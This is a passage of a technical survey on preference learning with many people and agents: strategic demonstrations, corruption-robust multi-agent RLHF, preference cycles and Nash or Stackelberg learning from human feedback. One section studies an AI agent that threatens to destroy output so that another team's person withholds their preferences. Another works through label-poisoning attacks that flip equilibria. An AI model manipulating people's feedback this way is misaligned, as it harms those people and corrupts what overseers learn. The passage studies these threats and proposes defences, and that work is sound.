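$$U_h=\alpha\,V_h(\text{own demonstration})+(1-\alpha)\,V_h(\text{robot's later behaviour}),$$

where $V_h$ is the value to person $h$ and $\alpha$ is the weight of the demonstration phase. When $\alpha$ is small, demonstrating is much like voting, and Gibbard's theorem applies again. Without randomisation, the only mechanisms that give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do are dictatorships and choices between two fixed outcomes.

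The paper tests this with two simulated people who each demonstrate a route through a small grid. The robot infers one reward from both routes and follows it. When the two people had similar preferences, the second did best by taking their own favourite route. When the first person cared about something entirely different, the second did better with a route that was worse for them during the demonstration but moved the inferred reward closer to their own preferences.

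Demonstrations have one advantage over votes: a person has to give up reward to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* studies a game in which people take turns choosing among several options and receive the reward each time, after which the robot makes one choice for everyone. Suppose a person's best option is worth 0.5 and the next best is worth 0.3. Each misleading choice loses them at least 0.2, and the robot's single choice is worth at most 0.5 to them. Over more than five turns, someone who misleads the robot at least half the time therefore loses more than they can gain. With more turns, the same becomes true of someone who misleads it only occasionally.

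Fickinger and colleagues call a game *collegial* if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. These actions then reveal people's preferences, and the robot needs neither a dictator nor a restriction to two outcomes. But the condition is hard to meet for a system that will act on its own for a long time. If the robot in the example made a thousand choices instead of one, each person would need more than 5,000 turns for the same argument to hold.

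Honest demonstrations also show only each person's favourite option, so the robot still doesn't know whether there is a compromise that everyone would find almost as good. The earlier paper proposes that the robot refuse to carry out a choice that the same person has already made, so that people go on to show their second and third choices. With $M$ options, the best achievable welfare is then at most on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$ times the welfare the robot achieves.

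### Changing what another agent learns

Even an honest person giving feedback may be under pressure from someone else's AI system. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) point out in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* that one agent can change a second agent's behaviour by changing what the second agent learns from its human.

Their example has two teams, each made up of a person and an AI agent that must infer the person's preferences. The agents produce vaccines of two types, either 90 of one type or 50 of each. If a person puts a weight of $\theta$ on the first type, their team's reward is

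$$R=\theta N_1+(1-\theta)N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers produced. Both people first state which type they prefer. One agent, the manipulator, can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's person withholds their true preference.

Ward and colleagues do not specify the two people's weights. Suppose they are 0.8 on the manipulator's team and 0.2 on the other. Making 50 of each type gives each team 50. If the threat works and the agents make 90 of the first type, the manipulator's team gets 72 and the other team gets 18. The threatened person should give in, because 18 is better than nothing, but their own agent then learns nothing true about what they want.

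The proposed remedy is a *shared value prior*, which has agents assume that all people want similar things. The other person's statement is then evidence about what the manipulating agent's own person wants, and a threat would destroy that evidence. Under this prior, the two weights in the example differ by less than 1/18. If the two people state different preferences, their weights fall on either side of 1/2, so both lie between 4/9 and 5/9. In that range, 50 of each type is better for both teams than 90 of one. The manipulating agent therefore does better by listening than by making threats.

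The prior works in this example because it leaves the agents little to disagree about. With weights of 0.52 and 0.48, making 90 of the first type would give the manipulator's own team only 46.8, so winning the dispute would be a mistake. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the prior is false. An agent that believed it would hear the two people disagree, conclude that its own person is nearly indifferent, and accept 50 when it could have had 72. The threat would disappear only because the agent misunderstood its own person, who would then have a reason to switch to an agent without the prior.

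In a longer account with the same title, Ward (2022) lists other ways the remedy could fail. The agent may gain more from influencing the other person than from learning from them. A threat can also be informative, since the person's response shows how much they care. An agent that values information highly might interrogate people to get it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the remedy is temporary at best. Once the agent has learned what its own person wants, the other person's honest statements no longer help it, and the threat becomes attractive again. Ward agreed that this is a problem and suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences that change over time. The protection would still last only while the other person's feedback helped to resolve the uncertainty.

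Ward also proved that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and the choice of behaviour doesn't depend on what the person wants, then the person's behaviour contains no information about their reward. An observer who only suspects such manipulation can face the same difficulty. Inverse reinforcement learning would still find a reward that fits the observed behaviour, but that reward might be the manipulator's.

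An agent could influence people's feedback without threatening them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. An agent that could shape those beliefs could change what people teach another agent, even if those people answer honestly.

### Lies, mistakes and the evidence for each

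There is little direct evidence that labelers distort their answers to steer a shared model. The theoretical papers construct cases in which lying would benefit a labeler, but they don't observe anyone lying. The closest experiment is *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), in which people used a custom music player. Participants who were told that the system relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who were told that it mainly tracked listening time.

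People evidently adjust their feedback when they know how a system will use it. But the participants were shaping their own recommendations and had nobody to outvote, and they may have pressed "like" more often to make their real tastes clear. The peer-prediction experiment shows that paid workers will give false reports when those reports earn more, though they wanted money, not influence.

Most individuals also have little incentive to exaggerate. If a thousand labelers supply equal shares of the data, each controls a thousandth of the pooled result, and a contractor may never use the product. Exaggeration seems more likely where a few people supply much of the feedback, where an organised group can coordinate, or where a company's own agents rate the behaviour of a competitor's.

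Honest error is much better documented than deliberate distortion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot, influenced by the wording. People may also interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, and so answer different questions. These errors do not simply average out. In two datasets of ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed, for 18.6% of prompts, the majority's judgement about harm.

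An honest labeler can also misjudge what the agent will do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of someone who prefers a risky path because they expect the trained agent to navigate it perfectly. If the agent is less capable than they expect, training on that preference could be disastrous. Paying labelers to be honest would not prevent this, because the labeler already reported their true preference.

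The usual checks for error can make exaggeration worse. Repeating a question, changing its wording or swapping the order of the answers exposes people who have no stable opinion. A labeler who exaggerates passes these tests easily, because exaggerating makes answers more consistent. In the first group of five, a filter for inconsistency would remove the honest labelers with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 long before it removed the exaggerator who reports −2.9.

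A better test for strategic answers is to vary whether the answers affect the model. A developer could reserve some questions for research, tell labelers truthfully that their answers to those questions won't affect the model, and compare them with answers to similar questions that are used in training. Honestly confused labelers should answer much the same way in both sets, while strategic labelers would be more decisive when their answers affect the model. For a proposed aggregation rule, developers can also simulate labelers and search for lies that benefit them, any of which would prove the rule vulnerable. An and Du warn that in learned auctions such searches often miss the best lie and make a mechanism look safer than it is, so failing to find a beneficial lie doesn't prove that a rule is strategyproof.

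## Limiting the damage from corrupted comparisons

Some false comparisons will enter a dataset whatever incentives the labelers face. Someone may hijack a labeler's account, a script may swap two columns, or a competitor may slip doctored recordings into a shared archive. If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is wrong, methods from robust statistics guarantee that the damage stays below a bound that shrinks with $\varepsilon$, regardless of who caused the errors or why.

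Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) sought such guarantees for several agents in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. Their dataset has $N$ records, each with two joint trajectories and $n$ labels, one per agent. An attacker reads the whole dataset and then arbitrarily changes the labels, trajectories or both in up to $\varepsilon N$ records. In a dataset of 100,000 records with $\varepsilon=1\%$, the attacker controls 1,000 records and can concentrate them where they do the most harm. Because each record has a label for every agent, these records can distort all the agents' reward models at once.

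### How one agent's labels change everyone's behaviour

Suppose the attacker changes only the first hunter's labels in the stag hunt. Honest labelers prefer the joint hunt to that hunter's defection in 73% of comparisons, so reversing slightly more than 23% of these comparisons makes defection look better. If these comparisons make up 2% of the dataset, the attacker needs to change less than 0.5% of the records. Under the fitted rewards, the first hunter should always take hares. The second hunter's labels are intact, but that hunter's best response is to take hares too, so each hunter gets 3 instead of 4.

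Sometimes the error in one agent's reward changes only the other agent's behaviour. Suppose a win in matching pennies is worth 1 and a loss −1, but corrupted labels make a match on heads look worth 3 to the first player, who wins when the coins match. At equilibrium, each player randomises so that the opponent is indifferent between heads and tails. The second player therefore plays heads a third of the time instead of half, while the first player still plays each side equally often. In the true game, the first player could now gain 1/3 per round on average by always playing tails.

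The second attack increases the Nash gap, but the first does not, because (Hare, Hare) is an equilibrium of the true stag hunt. The guarantees below limit only what agents can gain by deviating, so they do not prevent an attacker from moving the agents from a good equilibrium to a bad one.

### Fitting rewards to partly false data

The first step is to fit each agent's reward by *trimmed maximum likelihood*, which ignores the records that fit worst. Let $x^k$ be the difference between the features of the two trajectories in record $k$, and let $o_i^k$ be $+1$ if the label for agent $i$ favours the first trajectory and $-1$ otherwise. The estimate is

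$$\hat\theta_i=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{k\in S}\log\sigma\big(o_i^k\,\theta\cdot x^k\big).$$

Searching every subset $S$ would take too long, so the algorithm keeps the $(1-\varepsilon)N$ records that the current reward explains best, refits the reward to them, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) trace this kind of heuristic back to Legendre in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*. They prove that the procedure ends close to the true parameters even if it never finds the best subset. For two-way choices with corrupted labels, the error is of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

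Trimming does not identify the false records. For example, in 1,000 comparisons between two outcomes whose true rewards differ by 1, honest labelers would split 731 to 269. The attacker can alter 50 of these comparisons, and trimming removes 50 records.

| Attack | Labels after attack | Ordinary estimate | Trimmed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 731 to 269 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 50 labels moved to the worse outcome | 681 to 319 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
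| 50 labels moved to the better outcome | 781 to 219 | 1.27 | 1.53 |

Trimming always removes minority answers here, because the fitted model gives them the lowest probability. This undoes most of the attack that makes labelers look confused, but increases the error when the attacker makes them look more decisive. Trimming also distorts clean data, since some honest labelers pick the worse outcome. The method still has a guarantee because these errors shrink with $\varepsilon$. With 5 altered labels instead of 50, the trimmed estimate in the last row would be 1.04.

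No estimator can avoid an error of order $\varepsilon$. Honest labelers would also produce a split of 681 to 319 if the true difference were 0.76, so no estimator can tell that game from the attacked one using the data.

Altered trajectories need further treatment because an attacker can invent a recording with features so extreme that it pulls the fit towards itself and then appears well explained. The remedy is to rescale the features so that they vary equally in every direction, and to filter out abnormal records before trimming. Awasthi and colleagues assumed that engineers know how the honest features vary. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates this robustly from part of the data, and Nika and colleagues use the same procedure for each agent.

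### From uncertain rewards to a joint policy

Since the fitted rewards may still be wrong, the algorithm surrounds each estimate with a confidence set that contains the true reward with high probability. Under uniform coverage this set is a small ball. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. For every situation and joint action, find the highest and lowest reward in each agent's set.
2. Starting from the last time step and working backwards, use the highest rewards to compute an optimistic value for each agent's best deviation from each joint policy, and the lowest rewards to compute a pessimistic value for following it.
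3. Return the joint policy with the smallest total difference between the two, which is the cautious estimate of the Nash gap described earlier.

Step 2 uses a robust form of regression, because false trajectories distort what the learner believes about how the game unfolds.

Suppose corruption leaves every reward in the stag hunt uncertain by 0.3 in either direction. When both hunt the stag, each hunter's reward could be as high as 4.3 or as low as 3.7, and defecting yields at most 3.3, so the estimated gap is 0.6 per hunter, or 1.2 in total. The total is also 1.2 when both hunt hares, but 5.2 when only one hunts the stag. The algorithm therefore rules out the mismatch but can't separate the better equilibrium from the worse one. Small errors in the estimates will determine which it selects, and an attacker may be able to introduce those errors.

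### The extra step under unilateral coverage

If the data cover only an equilibrium $\pi^*$ and each agent's deviations from it, some rewards barely affect the recorded comparisons, and the trimmed estimate of them can be far from the truth. The confidence set can therefore no longer be a small ball around the estimate. Nika and colleagues instead include every reward that fits the comparisons almost as well as the trimmed estimate does. The allowed difference in fit grows with $\varepsilon$ and shrinks with more data.

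The algorithm then searches this set for an unfavourable reward, one that makes the Nash gap of $\pi^*$ large, and returns the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap under that reward. It searches by gradient ascent, returning to the set whenever a step leaves it. Each step needs the gradient of the gap, which depends on the unknown $\pi^*$. When rewards are linear in the features, this gradient is the difference between the average features when an agent deviates from $\pi^*$ and the average features when no agent does. Nika and colleagues replace it with the difference between the average features of the two policies that generated the recordings, using a robust average to limit the attacker's influence.

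This substitute is crude because it is the same for every agent and doesn't change as the reward changes, so every step pushes in the same direction. Nika and colleagues argue that the substitute is accurate enough along the directions that matter for $\pi^*$. But their proof also treats the policy chosen for the one fitted reward as nearly stable under the true reward, which does not follow.

A two-day hunt shows the problem. On each day, hunting the stag together earns each hunter 4, while a lone defector earns 5. Each day is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and the equilibrium is to take hares on both days. The data cover this equilibrium and all single-hunter deviations from it. They also include many recordings of joint stag hunts on both days, but none of a joint hunt on only one day. The algorithm can learn from comparisons that two joint hunts are worth 8 to each hunter, but not how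 the 8 divides between the days. Because the model allows rewards to differ by day, 6 on the first day and 2 on the second fits as well as 4 and 4. Under the 6 and 2 split, hunting the stag on the first day and hares on the second is an equilibrium, so the algorithm may return it, even though each hunter could actually gain 1 by defecting on the first day. More data of the same kind or less corruption would not rule out this error.

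The argument for Nash equilibria would hold if the algorithm scored each joint policy by the worst reward in the set *for that policy*. The score would then be at least the policy's true gap with high probability, and the score of $\pi^*$ would still be small, so the policy with the lowest score would have a small true gap. The algorithm would need a separate worst-case search for every joint policy.

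### What the three guarantees promise

The table gives the bounds that Nika and colleagues state, holding everything fixed except $\varepsilon$ and the number of agents. The last column shows how the corruption term changes when $\varepsilon$ falls a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%.

| Coverage | Target | Corruption term | Running time | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nash equilibrium | nearly $n\varepsilon$ | intractable | about 100 times smaller |
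| Unilateral | Nash equilibrium | $n\sqrt\varepsilon$ | intractable | 10 times smaller |
| Unilateral | Coarse correlated equilibrium | $n\sqrt\varepsilon$ | quasi-polynomial | 10 times smaller |

"Nearly" allows for a factor that grows slowly as $\varepsilon$ falls. For two agents and 95% confidence, this factor roughly doubles over the range in the table, so the part of the bound that includes it shrinks only about 48-fold.

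The first two methods are intractable because they must compare all joint policies. The third aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, whose drawbacks are discussed in a later section. It works backwards through the game and solves a small game at each step with Optimistic Hedge, a learning rule that shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Stopping after $T$ rounds adds an error of order $Hn^2/T$, where $H$ is the length of the game, so running more rounds reduces the error. But this method also relies on a single fitted reward, so the flaw in the proof affects it. The repair above doesn't provide an efficient algorithm.

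Its running time includes a term $(nd)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Cleaner data allow a better guarantee but take longer to process, because cutting $\varepsilon$ from 1% to 0.01% doubles the exponent and so squares this term.

The number of agents multiplies every bound, mostly because the Nash gap adds up the gains of all the agents. The number of features, $d$, may grow much faster than the number of agents. If nothing is known about how joint actions resemble each other, each joint action needs its own feature, so ten agents with five actions each need 9,765,625 features per situation. The guarantees are useful for large groups only when a short list of features describes every agent's rewards and the dynamics of the game.

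Collecting more records shrinks a separate error term of order $n/\sqrt N$, but it doesn't reduce the corruption term if the same fraction of records is false. The first guarantee also requires $N$ to be at least of order $H^{3/2}(d+\log(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. For two agents, ten steps, 20 features and 95% confidence, this is about 7.5 million records at $\varepsilon=1\%$ and 75 billion at 0.01%, ignoring an unknown constant factor.

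The length of the game is the most serious limit. The bound under uniform coverage contains a factor of $e^H$, which is about 22,000 for ten steps. At $\varepsilon=1\%$, the bound exceeds any gap the game could have, unless the unstated constants are very small. The factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which an honest labeler comparing two returns that differ by 10 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. The size of the difference can be estimated only from how often these mistakes occur, and a 1% attack produces far more false answers than honest labelers do. The two square-root bounds omit a similar constant, which can also grow exponentially with $H$.

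### What is lost compared with one agent

Mandal and colleagues studied the same kind of attack on a single learner. With uniform coverage, their loss in return is also nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under a weaker condition, roughly that the data cover the policy the learner is competing with, their first method has a loss of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so a hundredfold cut in corruption lowers the loss only about threefold. This method estimates gradients by repeatedly calling an existing robust learning algorithm, treated as a black box, with slightly different rewards. Their second method gets the gradient directly and has a loss of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ under a somewhat different coverage condition, in polynomial time.

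The stated rates for several agents match the best of these single-agent rates, but the rest of the guarantee is weaker. The second single-agent method relies on rewriting the problem as a pair of linear programs, and Nika and colleagues note that no analogous theory exists for Markov games. The data must also cover every agent's deviations, and agents that meet the bound may still be stuck in a poor equilibrium, such as everyone hunting hares in a stag hunt.

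It is also unknown whether $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is the best possible rate under the weaker coverage conditions. The known lower bounds are linear in $\varepsilon$, so a better method might exist.

### Linear games, a known $\varepsilon$ and no experiments

All these results assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Nika and colleagues say they make this assumption because existing work on corruption in more general games measures the corruption through observed rewards, which preference data lack, and because they know of no robust maximum-likelihood method that goes beyond generalised linear models. The theorems therefore do not apply to neural reward models, but engineers can still train one and drop the records with the highest loss. Awasthi and colleagues cite evidence that such trimming works well in practice when only the labels are false.

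The algorithms also take $\varepsilon$ as an input. If it is set too low, the attacker keeps some influence, and if it is too high, honest records are discarded. If 60% of labelers prefer one answer and 40% the other, trimming 10% of the records removes a quarter of the minority's votes and raises the estimated difference from 0.41 to 0.69. The filter for abnormal recordings could similarly discard rare single-agent deviations, which may look abnormal but are needed to recognise an equilibrium.

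No experiment has tested the multi-agent method. Nika and colleagues leave implementation to future work, and Mandal and colleagues describe their single-agent simulations in a large grid world as preliminary. The two intractable algorithms could be run only on very small games or in approximate form, and any approximation would need its own tests.

### Checking a dataset

The theory still suggests checks to run before training, the simplest of which is to count how many records support each comparison that matters for stability. Nika and colleagues require the data to vary in every feature direction by a margin of at least $5\varepsilon$. A practical version of this requirement is that no important comparison should be so rare that an attacker could rewrite most of its records. If defections make up 2% of the records and the attacker might control 1%, half of the evidence about defection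 could be false.

Engineers can also calculate what share of the labels would have to change to reverse each conclusion. In the stag hunt, it is 23% of the comparisons between the joint hunt and a defection. When many features interact, engineers can run a rougher version of this test by refitting the rewards with $\varepsilon$ set to 0, 1%, 2% and 5%. If any agent's best response changes between these values, the equilibrium depends on comparisons whose labels may be false, and trusted labelers should judge them again.

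Examining the discarded records separately can help distinguish honest mistakes from tampering or software faults. Honest mistakes should be spread over many labelers and fall mostly on close calls. If most of the discarded records come from one account, one day or one kind of deviation, tampering or a software fault is more likely. An even spread is only weak evidence against tampering, because trimming keeps false labels that agree with the majority. Comparing labelers' error rates on close calls can expose some of these false labels. A labeler who never errs on questions that the model expects people to get right 73% of the time is either unusually perceptive or not answering as the model assumes.

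Estimating $\varepsilon$ from disagreement alone is hard. Two honest labelers disagree 39% of the time on a question that 73% of labelers answer the same way, so an attack that corrupts 1% of the labels would be undetectable in a sample of ordinary size. Checking where the records came from is more informative. Engineers can compare stored labels with the labelers' original submissions and, where the simulator is deterministic, replay the recorded actions. If 300 randomly chosen records all match, the share altered after collection is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This check does not detect false labels that the labelers themselves submitted.

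Finally, engineers can test their own pipeline by corrupting a known share of trusted data, training the agents on the result, and measuring both the Nash gap and each agent's return. Random label flips are too easy a test, so the corrupted records should include flips concentrated on rare deviations, labels made more decisive than uncorrupted ones, and changes to only one agent's labels.

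## Finding a policy when preferences form cycles

Even honest, uncorrupted comparisons may not fit any reward function. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, and the labelers fall into three groups, each of which ranks the answers consistently.

| Ranking, best first | Share of labelers |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 40% |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B 80% of the time. The first two groups prefer B to C, so B beats C 60% of the time, and the last two prefer C to A, so C beats A 60% of the time. The majority preferences form a cycle even though no individual's do. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a population of this kind to compare training methods.

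A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three percentages add up to at most 200%, as they do here. If a preference model put them at 90%, 60% and 60%, either the model would be wrong or at least a tenth of the people would have to hold circular preferences themselves.

### What a reward model makes of a cycle

No reward can agree with all three majorities, because it would need $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$. A Bradley-Terry model can still be fitted. When labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the fit gives A a reward of 0.27, C a reward of 0 and B a reward of −0.27. It predicts that A beats C 57% of the time and that C beats B 57% of the time, but the majority prefers C to A and B to C. A ranks first because its large margin over B gives it the most wins in total. A policy that maximises this reward always answers A, although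 60% of people prefer C to A.

The result also depends on which pairs the labelers saw, as Pásztor and colleagues point out. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the remaining data perfectly, ranks A first, and predicts that A beats C 86% of the time. If the missing comparison is A with B, the model ranks B first, and if it is B with C, the model ranks C first.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the part of preferences that a reward can represent from the part it cannot. It splits the log-odds of each comparison into a difference of scores, $f(y)-f(y')$, and a cyclic part that averages to zero over each answer's comparisons. In the example, the scores are 0.33 for A, 0 for C and −0.33 for B. The cyclic part adds 0.73 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, which reverses the ranking by score in the last two pairs. The paper's preference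 model learns both parts for each answer. With one small base model, it improved accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 1.23 percentage points, so cycles seem to account for only a few of the errors ordinary reward models make on that test.

Other evidence also suggests that cycles are uncommon. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined PairRM, a small model that judges pairs of answers and can produce cyclic preferences. On real model outputs, only 1.4% of triples formed a cycle, and the closest Bradley-Terry fit was off by an average of 3.1 percentage points per pair. However, PairRM is one automated judge, and a population with sharply divided values could behave differently.

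### A mixture that no answer beats

Each answer in the example loses to another, but a policy can choose among them at random. In a three-way cycle, the right weight for each answer is proportional to the margin between the other two. A leads B by 60 points, and the other two margins are 20 points each, so the policy should give C 60% of the time and A and B 20% of the time each. The table shows how often each answer beats this mixture, counting a comparison between identical answers as half a win.

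| Rival | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.5 |

No answer wins more than half the time, so no mixture of answers does either. B gets a fifth of the probability, even though 80% of people prefer A to B, because only B beats C.

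Papers on this subject measure the distance from equilibrium by the *duality gap*, which is the Nash gap when both players use the same policy. Without a KL penalty, it equals

$$\text{DualGap}(\pi)=2\Big(\max_y P(y\succ\pi)-\tfrac12\Big),$$

where $P(y\succ\pi)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to an answer drawn from $\pi$. The mixture has a gap of 0. A policy that always answers A has a gap of 0.2, because C beats it 60% of the time.

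Finding the mixture requires an opponent that adapts. Cai and colleagues describe an earlier method, IPO, that maximises the win rate against a fixed policy. If that policy gives each answer a third of the time, A wins 57% of the time against it, C 50% and B 43%. The best response is then to answer A every time, which is the same mistake the reward model makes.

### Nash learning from human feedback

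Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in December 2023 and published it the following year. Their full objective adds a KL penalty for each player to the two-policy game described in the first section:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb E_{x}\Big[P(\pi\succ\pi'\mid x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

The second penalty has a plus sign because the opponent is minimising. The penalties give the game exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy.

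They also shift that equilibrium. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, the mixture becomes 39% A, 17% B and 44% C, and C now beats that mixture 52% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this error but makes the equilibrium harder to find.

Because the game is symmetric, one model can play both sides. In each round of self-play, the current model $\pi_t$ produces several answers to each prompt, a judge compares them, and training raises the probability of the answers that win most often. The idealised update, known as mirror descent, is

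$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\;\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first two factors mix the current policy with the reference, and the last rewards success against the current policy.

The original algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a mixture of the current and reference policies as the opponent. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises later methods that simplified the procedure. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) estimates each answer's win rate against the current model and adjusts the answer's log-probability in proportion to how far that rate is above or below one half. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) minimises a squared loss over pairs of winning and losing answers, which avoids estimating a win rate for each answer.

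### Getting the final policy to converge

Self-play can cycle instead of converging. Suppose training on the three answers starts from equal probabilities with no KL penalty. A has the highest win rate, so its probability grows. Once A is common, C does best. Once C is common, B does best, and then A does again. The policy circles the equilibrium, and only its average over the whole run approaches the 20/20/60 mixture. Releasing that average would mean storing every intermediate model and picking one at random for each request.

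*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) can make the final policy itself converge without a penalty. Each round, OMWU takes a trial step using the win rates from the previous trial, measures the win rates against the new trial policy, and uses them to take the real step from the policy that began the round. Looking ahead damps the circling. Chen and colleagues compare how many steps several methods need to reduce the duality gap to $\delta$, ignoring logarithmic factors except in the last row.

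| Method | Steps needed | Which policy converges | Separate optimisation inside each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | $1/\delta^2$ | average | yes |
| MPO | $1/\delta^2$ | final | yes |
| ONPO | $1/\delta$ | average | yes |
| EGPO | $1/\delta$ | final | no |
| OMWU | $\log(1/\delta)$ | final | no |

The fast rate in the last row begins only after an initial period whose length depends on the game. The bound on that period grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the equilibrium that training approaches, so it can be enormous. The theorem also requires some equilibrium to use every answer. The three-answer example meets this condition, but adding a fourth answer that loses to all the others would break it, since no equilibrium uses such an answer. A language model can produce a huge number of bad answers, so the condition cannot hold for free-form text.

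In simulated games with 10 options, OMWU converged as the theorem predicts, while methods with a KL penalty stalled at a gap that depended on the penalty. With a neural policy and 100 options, OMWU also did better than the other methods. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge, possibly because each of their steps included only ten inner updates. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test OMWU on a language model.

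### Finding answers that the model rarely gives

The convergence results assume that the preferences are known, but in training, information about an answer is available only if the model produces that answer. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can fail for this reason. They construct a game in which self-play almost never samples the answers that would reveal the current policy's weakness, so the duality gap stays large. The number of samples needed to reduce the gap grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, the probability that the gap is still large after nine billion samples is at least one half.

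Nan and colleagues' remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), adds to each round a term that keeps the new policy close to the previous one. It also adds a second policy, the explorer, which searches for answers on which the existing data leave the most room for disagreement about the current policy. Comparing those answers removes the exponential dependence. Because the number of comparisons per round in the theoretical version grows with the cube of the round number, they built a lighter version, DENPO, for language models.

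Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, and every configuration was repeated three times. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline.

| Step size | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 2 × default | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| 4 × default | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 × default | 30.2% | 58.3% |

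The untrained model scored 34.8%. DENPO had no advantage at the default step size, but it still worked with much larger steps, and its best setting beat INPO's best by 4.6 points. INPO also improved the model substantially at values of $\beta$ below 0.01, so ordinary prompts are evidently far from the worst case in the theorem. The experiment supports the claim that the added parts stabilise training, but it provides less evidence about how much of the gain comes from exploration.

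### Letting the second player see the first answer

Pásztor and colleagues change the order of play. In their method, Stackelberg learning from human feedback, a *leader* gives an answer and a *follower* sees it before replying. Leaving out the KL penalties, the objective for each prompt $x$ is

$$\max_\pi\min_\omega\;\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\sum_{z}\omega(z\mid x,y)\,P(y\succ z\mid x),$$

where $y$ is the leader's answer and $z$ the follower's.

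The follower $\omega$ no longer has to guess the opponent's answer. In the example, it replies to A with C, to C with B and to B with A. Randomising doesn't help the leader, because the follower reacts to the actual answer, so the leader picks an answer with the highest win rate against its best reply. A and C both win 40% of the time, and B wins only 20%. The leader can therefore always give the same answer, which suits applications that need consistency, but it is no longer guaranteed to win half the time.

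The follower is also useful after training. If a user dislikes the first answer and asks for another, the follower offers one that more people prefer to it. If the three groups are the same size, three draws from the Nash mixture include a given user's favourite 70% of the time, while the leader's answer and two successive replies from the follower always include it. A system that avoided repeating itself would do just as well when only three answers are possible, but with a realistic number of possible answers, it helps to know which ones people tend to prefer to the last one offered.

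Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on preferences estimated from human ratings of five qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The leader's answers tied with those of Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons judged by the preference model. The follower's revisions beat Nash-MD's answers 59.4% of the time and the leader's own answers 60.5% of the time. Each revision requires a second generation, so the comparison with Nash-MD is uneven. But when Nash-MD's model revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time, which suggests that most of the gain comes from training the model to revise.

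In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the leader scored 35.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and the follower 44.6%, compared with 8.8% for the starting model. But the follower's accuracy on a test of following explicit instructions was 61.9%, lower than the starting model's 67.5% and the leader's 71.7%. Revisions that appealed to the judge were apparently more likely to depart from what the user had asked for.

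### Playing against many opponents

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single opponent with a group. Policy $i$ maximises the probability that its answer is preferred to those of the $n-1$ other policies, minus its own KL penalty. In the main version, the opponents are earlier checkpoints of the same model, each given an adjustable weight so that training does not overreact to the latest checkpoint.

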